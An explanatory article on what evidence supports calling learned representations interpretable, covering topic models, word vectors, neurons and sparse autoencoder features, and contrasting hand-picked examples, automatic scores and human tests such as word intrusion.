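# Human judgement, automatic scores and hand-picked examples as evidence that learned representations are interpretable

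## What does it mean to call a learned representation interpretable, and how is the claim checked?

In machine learning, a *learned representation* is the set of internal numbers a trained model uses to describe its input, such as a newspaper article, a word or a photograph. The numbers get their meanings from training rather than from a programmer, so people have to work out afterwards what each one stands for. A *unit* is one element of a representation that someone tries to interpret.

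Researchers call a unit *interpretable* when people can make sense of what it responds to, but the word has no settled technical meaning. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to present something to a human in understandable terms. They observe that evaluation in the field relied largely on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They do not dismiss this notion, since people are the right judges of what people understand, but they object that it provides no way to compare two models or to tell whether a method that suits one application will suit another.

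### Four kinds of unit

A *topic model* takes a collection of documents without any labels and looks for themes that run through it. The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan brought to machine learning in 2003. The analyst chooses how many topics there should be, and LDA produces two tables. One table holds the topics. Each topic is a weighting over the whole vocabulary, that is, a probability for every word. The other table holds the documents, and describes each as a mixture of topics in certain proportions. Behind both tables lies a simple assumption about how documents come about: for every word, draw a topic according to the document's proportions, then draw a word according to that topic's weighting. The probability of word *w* in document *d* is therefore

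p(w | d) = Σₖ p(w | topic k) × p(topic k | d).

As a made-up example, if an article is 60% a film topic and 40% a computer topic, and "movie" has probability 0.02 in the film topic and 0.001 in the computer topic, then its probability in the article is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0124. Fitting the model means finding the topic shares and word probabilities that most plausibly produced the documents.

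*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) prints three topics from a fifty-topic LDA model of *New York Times* articles. The *top words* of one topic, those it gives the highest weight, are "computer, technology, system, service, site, phone, internet, machine". Another topic's list begins "play, film, movie, theater". Most readers will immediately think "computing" and "cinema", but the model contains only weights, so these names come from the reader. The study's *Times* vocabulary has 8,269 words, and a reader who names the first topic from its list has seen only eight of them.

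A *word vector* is a list of numbers that stands for a word, usually computed from the other words that appear near it in a large body of text. Each position in the list is a dimension, and the words with the highest values on a dimension are its top words. In one set of ordinary vectors, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, found a dimension with the top words "'ll, could, faced, lacking, seriously, scored", whose common theme is hard to identify. They then converted those vectors from 50 numbers per word to 500, with 98% of the values at zero. One dimension of the new vectors has the top words "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief", which looks like injury and its treatment. Another has "stadium, belt, championship, toll, ride, coach", which looks like sport except for "toll".

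Modern vision and language models are neural networks. Their basic element is the *neuron*, which combines many incoming numbers into one outgoing number, its activation. A neuron in an image classifier has an activation for every picture. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) worked with neurons of the classifier ResNet-50 that match clear concepts such as "lizard". A neuron in a language model has an activation for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models for neurons that track any of more than a hundred properties of text. They found some, mostly in the middle layers, that seem to respond to only one property, such as the text being Python code. Others, many of them in the early layers, respond to a jumble of unrelated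 phrases. They explain that a network may have to represent more properties than it has neurons, and so packs several into each. They also caution that their methods cannot establish that a neuron has exactly one meaning, even when it seems to respond to only one property.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a set of activations into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them at zero for any given token, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few that remain:

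activations ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ × vᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on the current token, vᵢ is that feature's fixed direction, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty keeps the list sparse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature, which became the best-known SAE feature, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic, which built the model and ran the study, describes it as active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it. In the same SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

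### Examples, scores and tests with people

Suppose a researcher says that a dimension of a learned representation is about injuries. To support this, she can print the dimension's top words and let readers judge, compute a score, or give people with no stake in the claim a task based on the dimension and count how often they answer correctly.

Printing examples takes little effort, which is one reason nearly everyone does it. Chang and colleagues remark that papers on topic models routinely displayed a few topics, and that these served, explicitly or implicitly, as a "qualitative evaluation" of the model. Readers can see that the displayed units look meaningful on the displayed inputs, but they can't see the other units. This can be enough to support a small claim. Templeton and colleagues present the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others only to demonstrate that interpretable features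 exist. They write that they chose these four for their straightforward interpretations and that the four do not represent the rest, and they examine randomly sampled features separately.

Automatic scores replace human judgement with a computation. For topics, the usual choice is a *coherence score*, which estimates how related the top words are, typically from how often they occur together in a reference collection of text. For neurons and SAE features, it is an *automated-interpretability score*, which measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity from a written explanation of it. These scores can be used where human judging would be impractical. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, for example, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model score 1,000 features in each of 90 SAEs. But the scores are based on word counts or a model's predictions,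 and don't measure human understanding directly. They can replace human judgement only if someone has already shown that they agree with it, so Doshi-Velez and Kim think such proxies are most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated them.

Tests with people can be demanding or simplified. In a demanding test, the people who would use the system do their real work with it, as when doctors make diagnoses with the help of an explanation. This directly measures what matters, but it is slow and expensive. In a simplified test, lay people do a small artificial task that keeps the essence of the real one. The classic example for topics is word intrusion, in which people look for a word that was added to a topic's top words and doesn't belong. Such tests can be very cheap. For each set of ten word intrusion tasks, Chang and colleagues paid eight online workers 7 to 15 cents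 each, for a total of 56 cents to $1.20.

Most crowd studies of neurons show raters the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a proposed description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to know whether the description fits the neuron's activity on all inputs, which is much more expensive to check because, in principle, people must label every picture in the dataset. They estimated that checking one description of one neuron would cost about $600, with three raters per picture. By choosing the most informative pictures and combining the raters' answers statistically, they reduced the estimated cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720.

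People also make mistakes. The same study measured an error rate of about 13% among its online raters, on neurons picked for having obvious concepts. If a rater with that error rate went through 1,000 pictures, only one of which showed a lizard, he would wrongly mark about 130 others as lizards. An accurate "lizard" neuron would then seem to have missed nearly all the pictures marked as lizards. A test with people comes closest to measuring what "interpretable" is supposed to mean, but its results can still be inaccurate.

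### Three claims under one word

Much of the confusion about evidence arises because "this unit is interpretable" can mean at least three things. It can mean that people can name the unit when shown what it responds to, that the name predicts when the unit is active, or that the unit helps somebody do a task, such as finding documents in an archive or changing how a model behaves.

Naming is the weakest of these claims, because people are good at finding a theme in a short list. A name also implies predictions about when a neuron is active, and these can be wrong in two ways. For a neuron named "French text", *precision* is the share of inputs activating it that are French, and *recall* is the share of French inputs that activate it. If the neuron responds only to French nouns, precision will be high and recall low. If it responds to French and a dozen other things, recall may be high but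 precision poor. Gurnee and colleagues use both figures to see whether a neuron is broader or narrower than the property they were looking for. A list of the inputs that most strongly activate the "French text" neuron could look much the same in either case, with every input in French.

Interpretability scores are even less direct evidence of usefulness. *Objectifying the Subjective (2025)*, which reports user studies of how people read topics, points out that neither coherence scores nor word intrusion measure how much a topic helps anyone explore a collection of documents. A common use of SAE features is *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while the model writes, to push the text towards a concept. Wang and colleagues gave each of their 90 SAEs an automated-interpretability score and a steering score, then checked in all 4,005 pairs whether the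 SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the two rankings always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if agreement and disagreement balance, was about 0.30. This means the rankings agreed in roughly 65 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 expected by chance. When they repeated the analysis with only the features that strongly change the model's next-word predictions, the association fell to about zero.

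This result calls for some caution because the study compares two automatic scores, both based on a language model's judgements, and no person assessed the features. The association also varied, from 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs to slightly below zero among the densest. Still, the result is decent evidence against the assumption that a feature whose name predicts when it is active will also be useful for controlling the model.

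*Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a survey of the field, proposes testing whether a model relies on a unit by replacing the unit's activations with reference values and measuring how much the model's performance drops. A unit with an accurate name can still fail this test, because the model may encode a fact about its input without using it.

### Validity and reliability

Reliability and validity, two concepts from measurement theory, help in judging all of this evidence. A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what its users take it to measure. A thermometer that shows 12 degrees and then 25 in the same bath of water is unreliable. If it is stuck at 20 degrees, it is reliable but not valid, because its reading doesn't depend on the water's temperature. A measurement can therefore be reliable without being valid, though an unreliable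 one is unlikely to be valid.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested common measures of how well a description fits a neuron. They made massive changes to the labels that record which inputs match the description, then computed the measures again. Many of the scores stayed the same, although a reliable measure would have changed.

Automatic scores can also be inconsistent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same SAE features repeatedly, each time with a fresh random draw of the text examples used in the evaluation. They measured consistency with the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 is good, and they count anything under 0.5 as poor. Across four automatic scores and two language models, their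 values ranged from −0.08 to 0.35. They state that they studied only reliability, not validity, arguing that a score has to be consistent before anyone can ask what it captures.

Human judgements also need to be checked for reliability. When Faruqui and colleagues gave three people word-intrusion tasks, the three agreed 77% of the time on the sparse vectors and 70% on the ordinary ones. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.45 and 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is only moderate, so one judge's opinion of a single dimension is weak evidence.

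Validity is harder to establish than reliability, because no instrument gives a unit's true interpretability for comparison. *Measurement Without Validity (2026)* uses the established term *construct validity* for whether an instrument captures the phenomenon at issue. Researchers usually assess this through several partial checks, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable? (2025)* gives a list of them that goes back to Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach. *Convergent validity* means that a measurement correlates with other measurements of the same thing, as a coherence score should with people's judgements of the same topics. *Predictive validity* means that it predicts something else observable, such as whether users find the documents they need. *Face validity* means only that the results look plausible, which is all a table of well-chosen top words can show.

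## Why are a few hand-picked examples weak evidence?

How well a table of five topics with sensible top words supports the claim that a model's topics make sense depends on how the author picked the five. *Cherry-picking* means choosing which examples to show after seeing how they look, deliberately or not. Much of it is probably innocent. An author with a thousand topics and room for five will print clear ones, because a confusing topic makes a poor illustration.

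### The selection argument

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If an author has enough units to search through, she can easily find five interpretable ones even in a model where most units are not interpretable. Those five examples are therefore weak evidence that most of the model's units are interpretable.

Suppose two models have 1,000 units each, and a *blind test* decides which units are good. People do a task such as word intrusion without knowing which model a unit comes from or what the model's author thinks it means, and the unit passes if they do well enough. In model A, 80% of the units pass. In model B, only 2% pass, so anyone who tries to interpret its units will nearly always fail. But that 2% is still 20 units, and model B's author needs only five for a table of examples. Both authors can therefore fill their tables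 with good units without lying. If a reader initially thought a table was equally likely to come from A or B, seeing the good units in it should not change that.

If someone instead draws the five units at random, the chance that all five pass is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, for model A and 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion, for model B. (This treats the draws as independent, which is close enough here.) Five passes would therefore favour A over B by about 100 million to one. A single random unit that passes favours A by 40 to one, so a reader learns more from one random unit than from five chosen ones.

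The table of five chosen units still gives some evidence, because it shows that at least five of the 1,000 units, or 0.5%, are good. In a larger model, five examples establish a smaller minimum share. For the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, that minimum would be about one in seven million.

The reader doesn't know how many units the author looked at. If both authors went through their units in random order, finding five good ones would typically take six or seven units in model A and about 240 in model B. A caption that gave the number of units examined would restore much of the missing information.

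A random sample also supports a statement about the units nobody looked at. Suppose that *n* units drawn at random all pass. If the true share of good units is *p*, the chance of this is pⁿ. The lower 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is exactly 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If five randomly chosen examples all pass, the lower bound on the share of the whole set that would pass is about 55%, because with any smaller share, all five would pass less than one time in 20. The bound rises to about 86% for 20 passes out of 20, and reaching 95% takes 59 passes without a failure. Five is a small sample, and one failure among the five would lower the bound to about 34%. Even so, five random passes support a much stronger claim than five passes hand-picked from a set of 1,000, which show only that at least 0.5% of the set passes.

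These bounds hold only if the researcher fixes the number of units before looking and reports the failures. If she draws five units, dislikes one and draws another five, she is hand-picking the examples again.

### Where selection enters

Choosing which units to show is the most visible kind of selection, but an author who picks units at random can still select in other ways.

A researcher can select which examples to show for a single neuron or feature. It may be active on thousands of texts, and a display has room for only a few. The usual practice of showing the top-activating examples is also a form of selection, even when nobody picks them by hand. In one experiment, van der Ben and colleagues drew ten texts at random for each explanation, but only from the 100 texts on which the feature was most active. They also found that the choice of text collection determined which features they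 could score at all, which they describe as a small selection bias.

The author can also choose which training run to show. Most of these models start from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different units. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this inconsistency makes research on SAEs less reliable. They measure how closely the features of two runs correspond, with 1 as a perfect match, and report that a well-chosen type of SAE can reach 0.80. That is high, but a feature that looks good in one run can still have no close counterpart in another. The author also chooses the layer of the network, the number of topics or features, and how many words to print. With 1,000 units, five training runs and four ways of displaying a unit, she has 20,000 possible examples. If one in a thousand looks good by luck, she has 20 of those to choose from.

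Picking examples after looking through many units creates what statisticians call a *multiple comparisons* problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing everything it had learned with random numbers. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through this randomized network and checks many components of the network's activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some components pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the network has learned nothing. A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes these false positives, but an author who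 searches by eye doesn't apply one, and usually can't, because she doesn't know how many units she looked at.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a formal correction for SAE features. It tests them against labelled data for a task and reports 129 discoveries with a false discovery rate of at most 10%, so on average over repeated use, no more than a tenth of the features on such a list should be false. This improves on inspection, but the procedure tests only whether a feature is related to the task, and people may still find the feature hard to understand.

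An author can even choer her selection rule after seeing the examples. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study explanations of the form "if this had been different, the model would have decided otherwise". Once the procedure and the ranking rule are fixed, they count any explanation other than the top-ranked one as cherry-picked. In one of their invented cases, a bank's model rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The explanation with the fewest changes is that she would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. The bank would rather not tell her that, so it announces that it ranks explanations by overall distance on a common scale, where this one scores 1.044. Another, in which she earns €26,000, has a permanent job and is a year older, scores 1.025 and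 ranks first. Both rules are reasonable, and she can't tell from the bank's letter that it chose its rule last.

An author can select units in the same way. They can be ranked by how strongly, how often or how rarely they respond, and the author can use whichever ranking puts the ones that look interpretable at the top.

Hinns and colleagues also asked whether an outside auditor could catch cherry-picking, and found that detection is extremely limited in practice, even when the auditor can see the whole procedure. Valid explanations differ so much that this variation often hides the effect of cherry-picking on standard quality measures. They conclude that it is better to set the procedure in advance than to look for cheating later. Readers of work on topics and features are in a better position than this auditor when an author publishes all the units, because they can draw a random sample,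 but in a worse one when the author publishes only a table.

### Why the label always seems to fit

Authors normally write a unit's label after looking at its examples, and then print the label above those same examples. The label is guaranteed to fit, because the author would have written a different one if it hadn't, so the fit can't count as a test of the label.

Readers are unlikely to notice, because a label changes how they read the words under it. For example, one sparse dimension from Faruqui and colleagues has the top words "stadium, belt, championship, toll, ride, coach". Under the heading "sport", every word but "toll" fits if the belt is a boxer's and the coach trains a team. Under "road travel", four of the six fit, namely "toll", "ride", "belt" read as a seat belt, and "coach" read as a bus. A reader who sees only one heading checks whether the words are compatible with it,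 which ambiguous words nearly always are, and doesn't ask which other headings would fit as well.

A *saliency map* is a heatmap laid over a photograph to mark the parts that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues reset a classifier's parameters to random values and found that several methods still drew nearly the same maps. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which traces outlines without using the classifier at all. Someone who reads the label "cat" and sees the cat's ears highlighted will feel that he understands the decision, whatever the classifier did. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, cite this case to show that visual inspection can't distinguish a map that depends on the model from one that only traces edges, and they quote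 Adebayo's warning about confirmation bias.

People can also find a convincing theme in a unit's examples when the unit isn't meaningful. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), people found patterns about as often in the strongest examples of random directions as in those of a model's own coordinates. A label becomes testable only when people have to apply it to examples its author didn't use to write it, and can get them wrong.

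### The critics

Complaints about hand-picked examples are common in the field. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers too often assume, without checking, that a method faithfully represents the model and that the examples shown faithfully represent the phenomenon. They write that looking at pictures can lead to cherry-picking "intentionally or unintentionally" and can work like a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they expect to see. They add that nobody can inspect enough pictures to cover all the models, inputs and settings that a general claim is about.

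Their deeper objection is that many claims about neurons rule nothing out. One of their examples, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function", is unfalsifiable because nobody can say what would count as evidence against being a "foundation". Another, "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons", makes only a weak prediction, since a large network may contain a few such neurons by chance. A gallery of curve neurons supports nothing stronger than this. A better hypothesis predicts that the network will become less accurate when researchers switch selective neurons off. The strongest version concerns a specific feature, such as curves. It predicts that switching off curve neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, and will reduce it more the more selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network may represent curves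 across many neurons at once, in which case removing that shared pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos give a good example of how a well-known result can mislead. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text, and the "sentiment neuron" became well known. Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest switched it off and found that the network could recognise sentiment almost as well as before. Radford's finding stands, because the neuron did track sentiment, but anyone who inferred that the network's ability to recognise sentiment was located in that neuron was mistaken. Leavitt and Morcos add that switching off one neuron in a finished network is itself a limited test. The network learned its task with that neuron in place, so the test can't show whether it needed to learn such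 a neuron at all.

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks and concluded that "cherry-picking is harmful and pervasive", though it doesn't quantify how pervasive. Researchers often judge methods by their best cases, often in toy models, even though several studies have found methods that work well on only a fraction of examples. This leads people to overestimate the methods. It also affects which methods get developed. If a method earns its reputation by explaining the parts of a network's computation that are easy for people to describe, researchers will keep improving methods that can explain only those parts.

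Their remedy is to test methods on tasks chosen at random, or chosen by an opponent for their difficulty. They don't require every method to pass, but if one works only in limited cases, they want its developers to say so.

More recent work suggests that the field has accepted much of this criticism in principle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the early studies as largely manual, with researchers examining individual neurons and reporting qualitative findings. It also cites several papers from 2025 and 2026 that call for falsifiable and reproducible claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the situation to psychology's replication crisis, when many published findings turned out to be false positives. Psychologists responded with larger samples, corrections for multiple comparisons and *pre-registration*, in which researchers publish their plan before they see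 the results, to guard against choices made afterwards.

### How often do papers rely on chosen examples?

Nobody seems to have counted this directly, but three surveys of research on explaining AI models come close. The most useful is by Nauta and colleagues, who read 312 papers that each introduced a new explanation method at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33% of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing but are "potentially cherry-picked". Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation. Only 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies used experts in the relevant field. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

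In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) cover later work, using a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. None of the questions was about hand-picked examples. About 11% of the papers claimed a user study, and 56% claimed to test whether their explanations are faithful to the model. The researchers compared 25 of the language model's answers with their own and found 88% agreement, which is reassuring, but the check was very small.

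The difference between the two surveys' figures for user studies, 22% and 11%, may come entirely from which conferences each team covered, so it doesn't show that user studies have halved. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from two other conferences, one on computer vision and one on language, the share with user studies was between 19% and 20%. Both of those conferences are among the twelve that Nauta and colleagues covered.

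A third survey, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), found that only 0.7% of papers test their explanations on people. It covers the whole explainable-AI literature of the past decade rather than new methods at selective conferences. The rate of human testing evidently depends heavily on which papers one counts.

These surveys also deal mostly with other kinds of explanation, such as reasons for a single decision, and only partly with topics, neurons or features. They suggest that relying on examples alone was common in the 2010s and was becoming less so by 2020, but that tests with people have remained uncommon.

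### What chosen examples are good for

A single well-chosen example is still enough for some claims. If someone doubts that a language model contains any feature for a particular bridge, one such feature shows that it does, however many others the researcher looked through to find it. One example can also refute a general claim. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things disproves the claim that every neuron has a single meaning. Leavitt and Morcos regard existence proofs as weak in general, but they accept that one can be meaningful when there was good evidence against the thing existing.

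A researcher who claims only that a certain kind of unit exists may hand-pick the unit, but she still has to show that it does what she says on examples she hasn't selected. She also has to rule out luck, which is easy to do with new data. Suppose that 1,000 units are all meaningless, but each has a 1% chance of passing some test by accident. About ten will pass. If she tests those ten again on new texts, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one will pass again. A unit that she found by searching and then confirmed on new data is respectable evidence, as long as she says that she searched.

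Hand-picked examples are also good illustrations, because a reader who has never seen a topic or a feature needs a clear one first. Räuker and colleagues accept showcased successes as illustrations and for specific insights. Such examples mislead only if readers take them for a representative sample, and a caption that explains how the author picked them largely prevents that.

Hand-picked examples are also useful as a source of hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for building understanding and want researchers to start from it. Räuker and colleagues write that interpretability techniques "generate hypotheses - not conclusions". For example, someone who notices that a neuron's strongest examples are all in French can then test whether the neuron responds to French in general.

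Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the argument that a young field should collect striking cases first and worry about rigour later, as deep learning did when its methods ran ahead of its theory. Deep learning could wait for theory, they argue, because everyone could see predictions getting more accurate on shared benchmarks, whereas research on explanations has no comparably clear signal of progress. That seems right, and hand-picked examples make the problem worse, because a set of successes looks much the same whether a method is improving or not.

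Hand-picked examples cannot show how common interpretable units are, as the comparison of models A and B shows, or how complete an explanation is. After seeing five clear features, a reader still doesn't know how much of the model's activity the other features describe badly or miss. Similarly, five texts that fit a feature's label don't rule out that other kinds of text also activate it.

Hand-picked examples are also weak evidence that one method beats another, although papers often use them this way, printing a column of unclear units from the old method beside a column of clear ones from the new. Even if each column shows its method's best five units, the comparison favours the method that produces more units. Suppose that one unit in 200 is strikingly clear, both among 1,000 neurons and among 100,000 SAE features. The table would show all five of the striking neurons but only the best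 five of the 500 striking features, so the SAE column would look better even though the share of clear units is identical. A fair comparison would give the same blind judges an equal number of units drawn at random from each method. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a method with 80% good units and one with 60%, at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher needs about 80 units from each.

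## What did people see when they were asked to judge topics?

Before 2009, a paper on a new topic model usually printed a few attractive topics and separately compared the model with older ones, using a numerical score that was largely unrelated to the printed topics.

Blei, Ng and Jordan followed this pattern in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003), the paper that introduced LDA. They fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles and printed four of them under the names "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". They chose the four that contributed most to one example article, about a foundation's grants to New York arts institutions. The "Education" list starts with "school, students, schools, education, teachers", but further down it contains "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti". Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy were both presidents of Haiti in 1988. A reader who has seen the heading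 can easily overlook these names.

When Chang and colleagues presented *Reading Tea Leaves* at a conference in December 2009, they showed a series of such displays from earlier papers. One paper printed four good topics from a model with 400, which shows only that at least 1% of the model's topics were good. Another extracted 30 topics from the source code of the Apache web server and listed two, "for the sake of brevity".

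*A correlated topic model of Science* (2007) has a fuller display, a graph of topics from ten years of the journal *Science*. David Blei and John Lafferty removed by hand the topics that occurred very rarely and those that captured things like front matter from the graph. They disclosed this and put the full model online, so readers could check.

### Held-out likelihood

For the numerical comparison, papers typically used *held-out likelihood*, which is how probable a model finds documents that played no part in its training. This measure doesn't require a list of the correct topics for a collection, which nobody has, and it works for any topic model, whatever the application. Wallach, Murray and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models*, reason that a better model will, on average, give unseen documents a higher probability.

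To compute it, a researcher sets some documents aside, fits the model to the rest and estimates the topic shares of each unseen document. The model then supplies a probability for every word in the document, by the formula given earlier. The researcher takes the logarithm of each word's probability and averages the results. Many papers convert this average into *perplexity*, for which lower is better:

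perplexity = exp(−average log probability per word)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. In Chang and colleagues' study, LDA with 50 topics had an average log probability per word of −7.3214 on unseen *New York Times* articles, which is a perplexity of about 1,510 if the logarithms are natural. A model that had learned nothing and gave every word in the vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 8,269.

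Estimating the topic shares first is a shortcut, because the exact calculation sums over every possible assignment of the document's words to topics. With 50 topics and 100 words, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ assignments. Wallach and colleagues tested several common approximations and found them unlikely to be accurate, so some of the published figures were doubtful even as measures of fit.

The larger problem is that held-out likelihood depends on the topics only through the total probability of each word, and very different topics can produce the same totals. In the made-up article used earlier, which was 60% film and 40% computing, "movie" had probability 0.0124. Now replace the two topics with blends. Topic X is 70% film and 30% computing, and topic Y is the reverse, so "movie" has probability 0.0143 in X and 0.0067 in Y. If the article is 75% X and 25% Y, the probability of "movie" is

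0.75 × 0.0143 + 0.25 × 0.0067 = 0.0124,

exactly as before, and the same goes for every other word. As long as no article is more than 70% about either subject, the blended topics can predict the words exactly as well as the clean ones. But a person who read their top words could find film and computing mixed together in both lists.

### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

Chang and colleagues designed two tasks that test the topics directly. In *word intrusion*, a person sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the topic's top words. The sixth, the *intruder*, is chosen at random from words with a low probability in this topic, so that it is less likely to fit with the other five. It must also have a high probability in some other topic, because people might otherwise spot it merely for being rare.

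In the study's illustration, most people who see "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" readily pick "apple" as the intruder. If the words are "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, and will be right about one time in six.

This avoids the problem of labels that always seem to fit. Nobody tells the person what the topic is supposed to be about or asks whether it looks good, and their answer can be wrong.

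The score for a topic is its *model precision*, the share of people who pick the true intruder:

MP = Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω) / S

Here ω is the true intruder, iₛ is the word that person *s* picked, S is the number of people, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two words match and 0 if they don't. If the intruder is "apple" and seven out of eight people pick it, model precision is 7/8, or 0.875.

*Topic intrusion* tests the other half of a topic model, the share of each document that it assigns to each topic. A person sees a document's title, its first 500 characters and four topics, each shown as its top eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document. The fourth is chosen at random from the topics with low shares, and the person has to identify it.

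A wrong answer is worse for the model if the person rejects a topic that the model considered central to the document. The score, called *topic log odds*, takes this into account:

TLO = Σₛ (log θ_true − log θ_chosen,ₛ) / S

θ_true is the true intruder's share of the document according to the model, and θ_chosen,ₛ is the share of the topic that person *s* picked. Suppose the intruder's share is 0.05. Someone who picks it contributes log(0.05/0.05) = 0. Someone who picks a topic with a share of 0.15 contributes log(0.05/0.15), about −1.1, and someone who picks a topic with a share of 0.5 contributes −2.3. If six of eight people are right and the other two make one of these mistakes each, the topic log odds are (−1.1 − 2.3)/8, or about −0.43. The best possible score is zero.

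### The experiment

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, which differ in what they assume about documents' topic shares. *Probabilistic latent semantic indexing* (pLSI), which Thomas Hofmann introduced in 1999, makes no assumption and fits each document's shares separately. LDA assumes the shares come from a common distribution in which they are nearly independent. The *correlated topic model* (CTM), the model behind the *Science* graph, allows the shares to be correlated, so an article with a large share of genetics may be more likely to include some medicine.

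They fitted each kind of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to each of two collections: 8,447 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. This gave 18 fitted models. They held out 20% of the documents to measure likelihood.

The researchers took 50 topics and 100 documents from each fitted model and gave each item to eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. That makes 7,200 answers about words and 14,400 about documents, if every worker answered. They chose the topics for word intrusion at random, so the results describe typical topics rather than the best ones. After answering, workers could look at the "correct" answer, which the website presented as another user's response. Small trials had found that this didn't bias the workers.

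The researchers made the task easier by removing all proper nouns before fitting the models, because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. This makes sense for testing topics rather than general knowledge, but it also means that the workers judged tidier topics than many users would see. For example, it would have removed "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti" from the "Education" topic of 2003, and those words account for most of what is odd about it.

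### What the workers found

On held-out documents, CTM generally did best. These are the average log probabilities per word, where a value closer to zero is better:

| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.3214 | −7.3335 | −7.3384 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.2761 | −7.2647 | −7.2834 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.2477 | −7.2467 | −7.2382 |
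| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.5257 | −7.5332 | −7.5378 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.4629 | −7.4385 | −7.4748 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.4266 | −7.3872 | −7.4355 |

CTM comes first on this measure in only three of the six settings. It did better on another measure of prediction, coming first in five of the six. For that measure, the researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by predicted probability and recorded how high the words that actually occurred were ranked.

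CTM did worst when people judged the topics. LDA had the highest model precision in most settings, and pLSI's precision fell as the number of topics grew. LDA and pLSI also generally beat CTM on topic intrusion. A researcher who chose among these models by likelihood would often have picked the one whose topics people found hardest to interpret.

Chang and colleagues also plotted model precision against held-out likelihood and drew a trend line for each kind of model. The lines sloped downward, which they take to imply that there is often a tradeoff between interpretability and likelihood. The pattern was weaker for topic log odds: CTM's scores fell as its likelihood rose, but those of LDA and pLSI stayed nearly constant.

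Average model precision was mostly between about 0.65 and 0.80, far above the 0.17 expected from guessing. The study is often cited for its negative result about likelihood, but it also supports the belief that people can make sense of most topics. Earlier papers had backed that belief only with examples.

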